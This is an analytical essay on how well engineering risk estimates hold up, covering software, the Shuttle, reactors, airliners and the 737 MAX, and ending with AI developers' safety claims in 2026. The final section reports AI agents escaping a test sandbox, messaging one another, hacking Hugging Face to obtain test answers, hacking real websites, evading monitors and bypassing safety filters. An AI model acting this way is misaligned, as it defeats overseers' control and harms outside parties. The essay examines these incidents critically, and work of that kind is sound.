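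Software makes independence even harder to achieve, because identical copies of a program contain the same faults. Some engineers have separate teams write different versions, then let the versions vote on each answer. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, describe a well-known test of this idea in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 7 inputs in 10,000, but versions failed together much more often than if their failures had been independent.

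Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that program versions written by separate teams can fail together more often than expected, even if the teams never copy one another's mistakes, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each version fails on 10% of these and never on the rest. Each version then fails once in 1,000 inputs overall, but two versions fail together once in 10,000, a hundred times as often as multiplying their failure rates would predict.

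### Reliability that tests cannot confirm

Testing doesn't depend on a fault tree or an assumption of independence, and it works well for moderate risks. It is much harder to show by testing that the most critical aircraft systems meet their usual requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini consider this requirement reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years.

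Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, consider a computer with a 1 in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a rough estimate of the rate.

A test without failures is weak evidence that a program will keep running for much longer than the test. Littlewood and Strigini show that if someone starts with no knowledge of a program and sees it run for *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without one is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000, a 9% chance of another 10,000, and a one-in-a-million chance of another billion. People with relevant experience can reasonably be more confident,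 but almost all of that confidence comes from the experience, not the test.

Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In one military command system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

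Littlewood and Strigini found that other kinds of evidence helped less than developers hoped. If a company's method has met an extreme target on all of its first ten projects, and nothing else is known about the method, the chance that the next project will also meet the target is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 92%. A mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, but the specification may omit something about the real world.

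Faster computers have since made much longer simulated tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that this shifts the doubt to whether the simulation is realistic and whether the software that checks the answers is correct. Both are forms of model error. Requirements had also become stricter. The design for Britain's Sizewell B reactor required a protection system that failed at most once in 10 million demands, while the proposed British version of the EPR reactor allowed only one failure in a billion.

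These limits don't apply equally to every system. Butler and Finelli accept that tests could confirm extreme reliability for a slow system that engineers can test much faster than it normally runs. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. A system may also be extremely reliable before anyone can show it. For a long time, American telephone switches reportedly met a target of at most three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990.

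### Measuring the missing risk

If neither calculation nor testing can establish a very low risk, analysts might estimate how much they usually miss. Devanney, an engineer who writes about nuclear power, thinks this is hopeless. He argues that a reactor can release radiation in infinitely many ways, so the next release will probably follow a path that analysts never listed. But infinitely many unlikely paths can have a small total probability, just as the sum ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … never exceeds 1.

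Benjamin and colleagues tried to measure, from experience, how much risk a calculated probability leaves out. For several technologies, they compared the total risk in the early years with the part that analysts could have assessed at the time.

| System | Total risk as a multiple of assessable risk |
|---|---|
| Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, first flights | 10 |
| Early nuclear reactors | 4 to 10 |
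| Hydro-mechanical devices | 6 |
| Shuttle before Challenger's last flight | 5 |
| American Atlas rocket, first flights | 3 |
| US Army systems | 3 |
| Shuttle before its 87th flight | 3 |
| American Delta rocket, first flights | 1 |

The figure for Delta is low because engineers based the rocket on an earlier one, Thor, which had failed on five of its first ten launches, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable.

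For the Shuttle, the factor of 5 is the ratio between two versions of NASA's recalculated risk, one with and one without what the agency had learned from its two accidents. The version without those lessons still uses nearly everything else NASA had learned by 2011. A very good PRA might have given that result in 1986, but no one made such an estimate. Multiplying NASA's actual figure of 1 in 100,000 by 5 gives 1 in 20,000, which is still much too low.

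Luck also affects these factors. If Challenger and Columbia had landed safely, the measured gap would have been smaller, even though the Shuttle would have been just as dangerous.

The reactor figures have the same weakness because they come from very few accidents. The factor of 4 is the ratio of three core melts to the 0.75 expected worldwide from the Reactor Safety Study's estimates. Its 95% confidence interval is about 0.8 to 12, so the data don't exclude a factor of 1. Benjamin and colleagues also classify Fukushima as a known risk, but concede that others would call it underappreciated. On that view, the count of accidents from known risks, which seemed to match the study's prediction, would be zero.

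Two of the other factors depend on an assumption about technology. Early hydro-mechanical devices had up to 12 times the risk of mature ones. Benjamin and colleagues assumed that better technology accounted for a factor of 2, as it seemed to for the Shuttle, and attributed the remaining factor of 6 to missing risks. If technology had accounted for a factor of 4, missing risks would account for a factor of only 3.

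### Using a multiplier in advance

Benjamin and colleagues propose adding a margin to the calculated risk of a new system. The margin equals the calculated risk if the technology is familiar and safety comes before cost and schedule. It is four times the calculated risk if the technology is new, the project is under significant time pressure, and cost or schedule matters at least as much as safety. In the most extreme cases, the margin is up to nine times the calculated risk, which makes the total ten times the calculated risk. The margin can fall to zero after at least 125 flights or similar uses if the risk has clearly levelled off.

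These categories seem sensible, but each is based on very few programmes. The lowest margin for a new system comes from Delta, the next from Atlas, most of the evidence for a margin of four from the Shuttle, and the highest margin from the Soviet rockets. Sorting past programmes after their failures doesn't show that the categories will predict how the next programme performs. Applying them would also mean admitting that cost or schedule rivals safety, which managers may be reluctant to do. The *NASA System Safety Handbook*, by Dezfuli, Benjamin and colleagues, gives similar guidance, but all three of the paper's authors helped write it, so it is not independent support.

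Even a well-chosen multiplier may be the wrong kind of correction for a very low estimate. Multiplying 1 in 10 million by 10 gives 1 in a million, while the model-error formula, with the same 1% and 2% as before, gives about 1 in 5,000. Using a multiplier means assuming that missing risks shrink in proportion to known ones. Benjamin and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that some precautions work against many dangers. For example, the in-orbit inspections NASA introduced after Columbia could find damage from meteoroids as well as foam. But they accept that the argument fails when engineers fix one specific fault. Adding a third identical valve lowers the calculated risk without protecting against anything that disables all three.

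A multiplier is easier to defend as a design margin than as a forecast. If the highest acceptable risk is 1 in 270 per mission and experience suggests that the total risk is five times the calculated risk, the calculated risk should be no higher than 1 in 1,350. This would leave some room for missing risks of the usual size, but not for an error as large as the one in NASA's estimate of 1 in 100,000.

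## Estimates that held and estimates that were too high

The cases in the earlier sections are famous because they ended in disaster or heavy losses, so they cannot show how often institutions underestimate risk. Nobody seems to keep a complete register of engineering risk estimates and their outcomes. Sound estimates are usually not investigated, and some estimates never become public, like those in the pessimistic Apollo study that NASA stopped.

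A useful register would list each estimate before the outcome is known, with the exact failure it covered and the number of flights or years it applied to. It would include every estimate of a given kind, such as one for every licensed reactor, not just the ones people remember. It would also count the years without failure and note when an owner changed the design because of the estimate.

Analysts could then add up the stated probabilities and compare the total with the number of disasters. If 1,000 independent projects each have a stated lifetime risk of 1 in 1,000, there should be about one disaster. If the true risks are ten times higher, there should be about ten. The chance of five or more disasters is 0.4% in the first case and 97% in the second, so analysts could probably use the register to tell the two cases apart.

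Overestimates are especially hard to find. If engineers put a dam's yearly risk of collapse at 1 in 1,000 and the true risk is 1 in 100,000, the dam would have a 97% chance of standing for the next 30 years even at the higher risk. And if the owner strengthened the dam because of the estimate, its survival doesn't show that the estimate was wrong.

### The one-in-a-billion target for airliners

Airliners come closest to having such a register, because regulators assess every new type and thousands of nearly identical aircraft then fly for decades. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American aviation regulator, sets a limit for each way an aircraft's systems can fail, according to how bad the result would be:

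| Severity | Effect on the people on board | Highest probability per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The 1 in a billion figure dates from the 1960s, when British regulators were setting standards for the supersonic airliner Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that the aircraft's own systems caused 10% of them. They therefore set a target of less than one per 10 million hours for all catastrophic system failures together. Checking that total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and limited each to an equal share, or one per billion flight hours.

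This target began with a rough accident rate, unlike NASA's 1 in 100,000. The 10% was also a fair guess, since 12.5% of 120 major airline accidents with known causes between 1982 and 1991 came from the aircraft's design or systems. The assumption of 100 possible catastrophic failures is weaker. An aircraft with 1,000, each exactly at the limit, would have a total risk of one per million hours, as high as the rate for all kinds of accidents in the 1960s.

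The FAA does not rely on the calculated probability alone. It does not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, except in very unusual circumstances. A calculated probability of 1 in a billion is also not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The rules also limit how much a designer can gain by multiplying small probabilities. In one of the FAA's examples, a part has a 1 in 4 million chance of failing on a flight, and a second, hidden fault is present 4 times in 1,000. The combined probability is 1 in a billion, but the design still breaks the rules because a hidden fault of this kind may be present at most 1 time in 1,000.

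### Why the estimates have mostly held

Airlines had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, about one for every million miles flown. Downer calculates in *Book Review* that the same rate today would mean more than 7,000 fatal crashes a year. By the late 1990s, a passenger who took one random flight a day would have needed 19,000 years to reach an even chance of dying in a crash, a risk of about 1 in 10 million per flight. If design and systems caused an eighth of that risk, their share was about 1 in 80 million per flight, well within the British limit of 1 in 10 million per hour. This is only a rough check, because the two figures cover different sets of flights.

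The check also covers only the total. Testing a claim of 1 in a billion per flight hour for one particular failure would take much more flying, since a fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need about 67 years just to reach a billion hours.

In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer (2017) accepts that regulators' reliability estimates have usually been accurate, but argues that tests and models leave out too much for the calculations to be the reason. For example, engineers fire freshly killed birds into a running engine to see whether it survives, but experts still dispute which birds to use, how many and at what speed. He argues that, in practice, regulators look at how earlier aircraft performed and satisfy themselves that the changes in a new one will not make it less reliable.

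This works only if new designs closely resemble old ones. Manufacturers put electronic flight controls and composite materials into airliners only after air forces had used them for decades. The approach also depends on learning from accidents. Two Comet airliners were lost in 1953 and 1954 because cracks formed at the corners of their rectangular windows, a weakness that pressure tests had failed to reveal. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since. Downer extends the argument to other technologies in *Rational Accidents*, a book on why engineering tests and models can contain undetected errors.

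Concorde is his main evidence. It went through the same kind of assessment as other airliners, but its wings, alloys and cruising height were new to civil aviation. Only 14 entered service. They made about 50,000 flights in 27 years and had one fatal crash, in 2000. If Concorde had been as safe as an ordinary airliner, with a risk of 1 in 10 million per flight, the chance of any crash in 50,000 flights would have been 0.5%. It had no fatal crashes before 2000, but by the rule of three, even 50,000 flights without one would have been compatible with a risk as high as 1 in 17,000 per flight.

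The FAA gives its own methods more credit, attributing the good record to fail-safe design and to its qualitative and numerical guidance. The record of ordinary airliners can't settle the disagreement, because they have had both the calculations and many similar predecessors. Concorde had the calculations but no similar predecessors, so its crash supports Downer's view, though a single crash is weak evidence for a general theory.

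### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, was a new version of an airliner that had been in service since the 1960s, so it should have benefited from everything Downer describes. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

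Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the nose was too high. According to Fortune (2020), a single failed sensor triggered MCAS in both crashes. The rule against single failures applies only to catastrophic failures, and Boeing had rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major".

That rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would react within four seconds, which Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* describes as consistent with accepted FAA standards. Boeing also assumed that pilots would correct the aircraft's trim after each activation, so a second push would be no worse than the first. In both accidents, the false reading continued and MCAS kept pushing the nose down. The Ethiopian crew briefly switched off the motors that MCAS was using, but found the manual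 wheel too hard to turn and switched the motors back on.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, America's independent accident investigator, examined the assumptions about how 737 Max pilots would react. The NTSB's chairman said the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would", because they faced several alarms at once. According to Aerospace America, Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to those alerts together. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) adds that FAA guidance allowed such assumptions without giving clear direction on multiple alerts.

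If the sensor failed once in 100,000 flight hours, which would be acceptable for a major failure, pilots would have to recover from all but 1 in 10,000 of those failures to keep crashes to one in a billion hours. In reality, two crews failed to recover and one succeeded, on the Indonesian aircraft the day before it crashed. The FAA considers it infeasible to quantify pilots' errors.

Boeing had evidence against its assumption. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation and concluded that the result could be "catastrophic", according to Fortune's account of the House investigation. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames faulty technical assumptions, Boeing's lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the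 FAA. The majority party's staff wrote the report, but the NTSB's findings support its criticism of the assumptions.

In December 2018, after the first crash, FAA analysts calculated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. Despite this high estimate, the FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came three months later. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure titled its section on this analysis "Gambling with the Public's Safety".

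Downer, in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, calls the 737 MAX crashes avoidable and suspects that Boeing's priorities had changed. He notes that regulators can demand less scrutiny for a "light modification" but can never define one perfectly. The 737's long record was good evidence about its wings and engines but almost none about software that let one sensor control the tail. But his theory is hard to refute if people decide that a part was too new only after it fails. A fair test would require someone to rate how new each change was before the aircraft entered service.

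### Reactor accidents less deadly than feared

The clearest overestimates for reactors concern how many people an accident would kill rather than how often cores melt. The 1957 estimate of 3,400 deaths assumed that half of a reactor's radioactive material escaped into the air. A 1982 study for the NRC still included a worst case in which about two-thirds of the core's caesium escaped, starting an hour and a half after the accident began.

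The NRC's 2012 *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses* modelled severe accidents at two American plants, Peach Bottom and Surry. In the simulations, radiation escaped later than in the 1982 worst case, and at most a few per cent of the caesium got out. The analysts calculated an essentially zero risk of early death from radiation and a very small added risk of cancer.

The difference comes mainly from a better understanding of the physics. Earlier analysts had little data on melting fuel and chose pessimistic values. Later experiments and computer models indicated that fuel takes longer to melt through, and that much of the radioactive material sticks to surfaces or stays in water inside the plant. A slower release also gives people more time to leave.

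Real accidents partly support the lower figures. About half the core melted at Three Mile Island, but very little radiation escaped. At Fukushima, a few per cent of the caesium escaped and nobody died of acute radiation sickness, though the evacuation killed sick and elderly people. Chernobyl, which had no containment building, released far more, and about 30 workers and firefighters died within months.

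But experience has not refuted the estimate of 3,400 deaths. That was a worst case, and a few milder accidents provide little evidence about the worst possible one. The 2012 analysts left out the least likely accidents and modelled one reactor at a time, whereas three melted down at Fukushima. Downer worries that the worst accidents are neglected because they seem so unlikely. At the time of Fukushima, the NRC's models could predict the spread of fallout only up to 50 miles.

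The NRC also appears to have overestimated the chance of one kind of reactor failure. Radiation gradually makes a reactor's steel vessel brittle, so a sudden flood of cold water might crack it. In 1985 the NRC set limits on how brittle a vessel could become. A later reanalysis found the risk of a crack through the wall to be much lower, partly because earlier analysts had assumed the whole vessel was as brittle as its most brittle part. In 2010 the NRC allowed plants to use a less strict limit. Both estimates are calculations, and such cracks are too rare to check them against the operating record.

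### What separates the better records

Ordinary airliners have three advantages: frequent feedback, stable designs and independent investigation of accidents. Other systems had only some of them.

| System | Feedback | Stability | How the estimates did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary airliners | Millions of flights | Designs change slowly | Mostly held |
| Concorde | About 50,000 flights | New design | Probably too low |
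| Space Shuttle before Challenger | 24 flights | New design | Managers' estimate far too low |
| Bank value-at-risk | About 250 days a year | Markets and holdings changed | Too high before the crisis, then too low |
| Power reactors | About 440 in service | Many designs | Hard to test; the 1975 estimate fits the American record |

Frequent feedback is not enough, since the banks learned little about 2008 from years of daily tests in calm markets. Stability without feedback would not help much either, because an unchanging design can have the same undiscovered fault for decades.

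Independent investigation is harder to judge from the table because Concorde and the 737 MAX had it too, in both cases after people had died. Congress ordered changes in 2020, after the MAX crashes, and in its 2024 guidance the FAA asks manufacturers to document failure modes and pilots' response times more clearly.

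## AI developers' safety assurances and the incidents of 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, raised its rating of the risk that a misbehaving model would cause a catastrophe. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the rating went from "very low" in February to "low". Neither rating is a number, so "very low" is as hard to test as BP's "unlikely".

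AI developers also lack airlines' long experience with stable designs. Anthropic published safety assessments of new models on 24 July and 1 September, less than six weeks apart. In the second, it acknowledged having somewhat weaker evidence about the model's behaviour than it had for an earlier model, because its staff had used the new one less.

### Thresholds and the evidence behind them

A capability threshold is what a model must be able to do before its developer treats it as posing a new level of danger. Anthropic sets its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, tests each new model against them and publishes the results in a "system card". The table summarizes Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards.

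| Danger | What the model would have to do | Main evidence | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training | Expert panels, automated tests | Treated as crossed; risk low with safeguards |
| New chemical or biological weapons | Replace the few experts who could design them | Expert panels, a team exercise, automated tests | Not crossed, with "some uncertainty" |
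| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or dramatically speed up AI progress | Staff experience, internal measurements | Not crossed |
| Misalignment | Act autonomously and conceal it, while people rely on it heavily | Behavioural tests, monitoring, a chain of arguments | Applies to this model; risk low |

Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, and the results were often open to interpretation. Three chemistry experts tested the model as an assistant for designing weapons. Two compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third scored it zero. In another exercise, five biologists, each working with an AI specialist, planned a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the generalists' plans from the plant disease specialists' plans, and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

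That result seems uncomfortably close to replacing scarce expertise. But the specialists still did modestly better, and no panel expert rated the model as highly as a world-leading expert. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold for new weapons but kept the stricter biological safeguards it had given the previous model. Keeping them makes safety depend less on whether that judgment was right.

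The claim about automated research is easier to test. Anthropic's main evidence is that its staff use the model every day and do not find it close to replacing them. The company also runs CoBench, a test in which a model searches old company code, logs and messages for the causes of faults that engineers eventually solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85%. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, gives scores of 50.3% for Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1, and 62.8% for an unreleased model. A model that reached 85% might still fall short of a researcher, but Anthropic would have to explain why.

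Thresholds are a weaker check if a developer can move them. According to thezvi, Anthropic now defines the danger from new biological weapons more narrowly, as whether a model can substitute for scarce experts, which leaves out other ways a model might help create them. He expects a company to change a threshold if its model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects companies to act on an obvious danger that their thresholds miss.

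OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, describes its approach in its Preparedness Framework and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the second of which it wrote to meet legal requirements. The *Frontier Governance Framework* predates the incidents of July 2026 and defines severe harm partly in numbers, as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI writes that it estimates "the severity and probability of harm" for several dangers, but it gives no probability there, and its risk tiers describe in words what a model can do. American aviation rules, by contrast, set a maximum probability for each level of severity.

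OpenAI's policy is cautious in one respect. The company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the model is less dangerous. The American nuclear regulator did roughly the opposite when it approved the AP1000 reactor's building because it had no specific evidence that Westinghouse's computer models were wrong.

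### The argument for "very low"

Anthropic calls a model misaligned if a reasonable, fully informed person would find the processing behind its output unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the models Anthropic had in use in the summer of 2025 and found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that a model's own misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Anthropic gave almost the same rating to Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026.

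Anthropic has not always used its risk labels consistently. In the summary of its June 2026 system card for Fable 5, it called the alignment risk "low". A month later, it wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that it had assessed Fable 5 as posing "very low" risk. Because the company has used both terms for the same model, its change from "very low" to "low" in August is hard to interpret.

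The August Risk Report contains a more formal argument, which thezvi goes through claim by claim. Anthropic divides the danger into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that appears in most situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in some. For each, the risk is the probability that the misalignment exists, times the harm it would do, times the share of that harm that precautions would not prevent.

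This argument resembles a probabilistic risk assessment, but Anthropic uses phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" instead of numbers. If "very unlikely" means between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" means that precautions would fail between one time in ten and one time in two, the chance of a catastrophe is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200. That range is nearly as wide as the gap between the estimates of NASA's managers and its engineers, and someone who believed either the lowest or the highest figure could accept every step of the argument.

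Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they do. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false, because a model that could hide its reasoning might also deceive the tests and the monitoring. Several safeguards that rely on seeing what a model is doing can therefore fail from a common cause.

Anthropic again measured the ability to undermine oversight when it tested Mythos 5.1. In one test, LinuxArena, a model tries to complete a secret task without a monitoring model noticing. Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time without extended reasoning and 13.9% with it. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, succeeded 15% of the time in both settings, but against the weaker monitor Anthropic used at the time. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly more capable of undermining its oversight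 than Mythos Preview had been on release.

Anthropic risks repeating the way NASA came to accept O-ring damage by using the last accepted level as the standard for the next model. However, Anthropic published the increase and had improved its monitor in the meantime, whereas NASA flew the shuttle again with the same joint.

Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported a rating below "low". It raised the rating to allow for the possibility that those arguments were wrong, because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. thezvi disputes several of the claims but strongly agrees with this decision, and says he would have made the same allowance even if he had accepted nearly all of them.

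### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious incident happened at OpenAI. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI system had broken into its computers, but it did not know whose model was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack.

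OpenAI had been using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well the models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models ran as agents, meaning they could choose and carry out actions by themselves. OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its products because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. It relied instead on a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to keep the agents off the internet.

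Some agents got out and searched online for the answers to the test. They guessed that Hugging Face might have them. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its systems, ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, though GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of a model it sells, also took part.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several earlier signs of trouble. The table lists those that OpenAI's staff noticed at the time. The "shared service" supplied software to the agents.

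| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | Suspicious activity on the research network, which responders traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of the shared service | Staff took it offline, fixed the known flaw and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
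| 19 July | Unusual activity linked to ExploitGym | Staff stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed the signs and failed to act on them. That is a little too harsh about July, when staff took a service offline and reported a flaw in it to its developer. But they had fixed only one way out of a sandbox that agents had been trying to leave for two months. On 8 July, one day after the tests resumed, agents reached the internet through a different flaw.

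OpenAI writes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of the signals could have led to an earlier response. The May messages probably looked less ominous at the time than they do now. Hindsight is a weaker excuse for the decision on 7 July, because by then staff knew that agents under test had taken over a service meant to help contain them.

One team at OpenAI had seen the agents' messages in May, and the responders on 27 June understood that agents were using the shared service as a message board. Yet according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not see the significance of these messages on 5 and 6 July. This resembles what Vaughan called "structural secrecy" at NASA.

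OpenAI found the attack partly by luck. The alert on 19 July concerned agents that were attacking OpenAI's own systems and had not contributed to the break-in at Hugging Face. By then, agents had been able to reach the internet for 11 days. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

### Why the safeguards failed together

The shared service was a common cause of several failures. Agents needed it to install software, so OpenAI had to let them reach it from inside the sandbox. They used it to communicate with one another and to get onto the internet. An agent that found a useful password or technique could leave it there for others. Because the agents could share discoveries this way, only one had to find a way out, whereas 200 isolated agents would each have had to find their own.

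The test itself made matters worse, because an agent that cannot solve a problem honestly, and does not give up, has more reason to look for another way. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and its creators had said that some might be impossible. These 198 tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved.

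OpenAI also found that training had encouraged this behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to reproduce software it could not see. It broke into where OpenAI had stored the original, copied it and received a reward. During one of the training runs behind the research model, agents became more likely to probe systems they were not supposed to touch. The escapes were therefore not the rare, independent accidents that a simple failure rate describes.

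### What OpenAI had promised

The attack clearly contradicts the belief that the sandbox would isolate the agents. It is harder to say whether it contradicts OpenAI's published assurances. OpenAI had written in its Frontier Governance Framework that its "environments are continuously monitored", and its monitoring did raise alarms in June and July. But that statement was about protecting assets such as model weights, the files that make up a trained model. Monitoring can also work as described even if nobody stops a test when an alarm goes off.

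The framework may not have covered the research model, which was mainly responsible for the attack. It applied to models that OpenAI had released, and only "in some cases" to models it used internally. The research model was not intended for release, so there may have been no published risk rating for the attack to contradict. This is a serious gap. A model under test can be more dangerous than a finished product because its developer does not yet know what it can do and may have turned off its safeguards to find out.

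The attack fits the framework's description of "loss of control", which includes a model "evading the controls of a model developer". OpenAI had called most of its tiers for this danger "exploratory". OpenAI's account of the attack contains nothing close to 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, the framework's standard for severe harm, so the attack was a near miss by that standard. For cyberattacks, the highest tier includes a model that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came close to this, although no one had given them the goal of attacking it.

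OpenAI argues that its products are much safer than the models in the test. In experiments after the incident, it found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make the models over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the test. It also found that its system for reviewing agents' actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. The attack is therefore weak evidence against OpenAI's assurances about its products. But the experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI designed them after it knew which behaviour to look for. Estimating the remaining risk also requires knowing the risk before the hundredfold reduction.

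### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and cut the research agents' access to outside networks. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models, though they found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the model behind most of the attack, along with models derived from it.

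In its longer-term plan, OpenAI assumes that agents may break through any single barrier. High-risk agents now have to run in stronger sandboxes behind two separate layers of network controls. OpenAI is also extending a system that checks the models' written reasoning for signs of cheating or attempts to get around safeguards. Previously, it focused this monitoring on its own programmers' use of the models and did less of it during training and testing.

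OpenAI now expects safety, security and research staff to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. Of OpenAI's changes, this one best addresses what went wrong in June. The test on 27 June continued because responders saw no need to stop it. The Deepwater Horizon's crew also had a bad test result and no rule requiring them to stop. The new rule will help only if staff follow it when a pause is expensive, and many false alarms could make that harder.

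### Anthropic's three incidents

The events at OpenAI led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in its own records, and it found three incidents in which its models had hacked real websites. thezvi points out that Anthropic had not noticed any of them before this review, although it had argued that the risk was low partly because its monitoring would catch serious misbehaviour.

The three incidents weakened one of the arguments for the "very low" rating, though they did not disprove the rating itself, which was about catastrophes. A developer that misses three real break-ins has less reason to be confident that it would notice a model doing something worse. Anthropic drew a similar conclusion when it raised its rating, three weeks after writing that Opus 5 showed "no new concerning alignment properties".

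Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about 1 in 47,000. As with spills at oil wells, a break-in at that rate could be very unlikely in any one run and still have a 95% chance of happening at least once in a batch of this size. The rate is uncertain because it is unclear how many runs gave the agents unintended access to the internet. thezvi says all of them did, but members of Congress, in a letter to Anthropic, mention only that the company reviewed the runs. If a tenth of the runs had such access, the rate among those would be about 1 in 4,700.

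The letter, which the Office of Rep. Casar published, lists questions Anthropic had not fully answered. They include which models and what period the review covered, whether Anthropic could now confirm that there were no other incidents, and whether anyone had warned the company beforehand. The members of Congress also asked how one model had tried to obtain money and how close it had come to succeeding. Without these answers, outsiders cannot tell whether there were more incidents than the three Anthropic has found.

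Smaller incidents have continued. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, which could still mean almost 100 cases per million. Anthropic says the model was trying to finish its users' tasks and had no goal of its own. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a sandbox flaw to read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic rated this as low in severity.

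Anthropic's misalignment rating may be too narrow to cover cases like those at OpenAI. thezvi notes that it focuses on intentional harm and excludes honest mistakes, whereas much of the harm at OpenAI was a side effect of agents trying to pass a test. Anthropic considers eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as copying itself out of the company or sabotaging safety research. Like the fault tree with missing branches, such a list understates the risk if it omits a way that a catastrophe could happen.

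### The filters that were off

The August report also disclosed a failure in Anthropic's safeguards rather than in a model's behavior. Since May 2025, Anthropic had released models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that until April 2026 these filters did not run on any of the 133 million chats with Anthropic's contractors.

Contractors are probably less dangerous than anonymous users, because the company can identify them. But the case shows a limit of the evidence in system cards. Anthropic tests how hard it is to get past a filter, and a filter could do very well on those tests while having no effect on chats where it never runs. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the mistake. thezvi expected problems at least as bad and was surprised that Anthropic disclosed so many.

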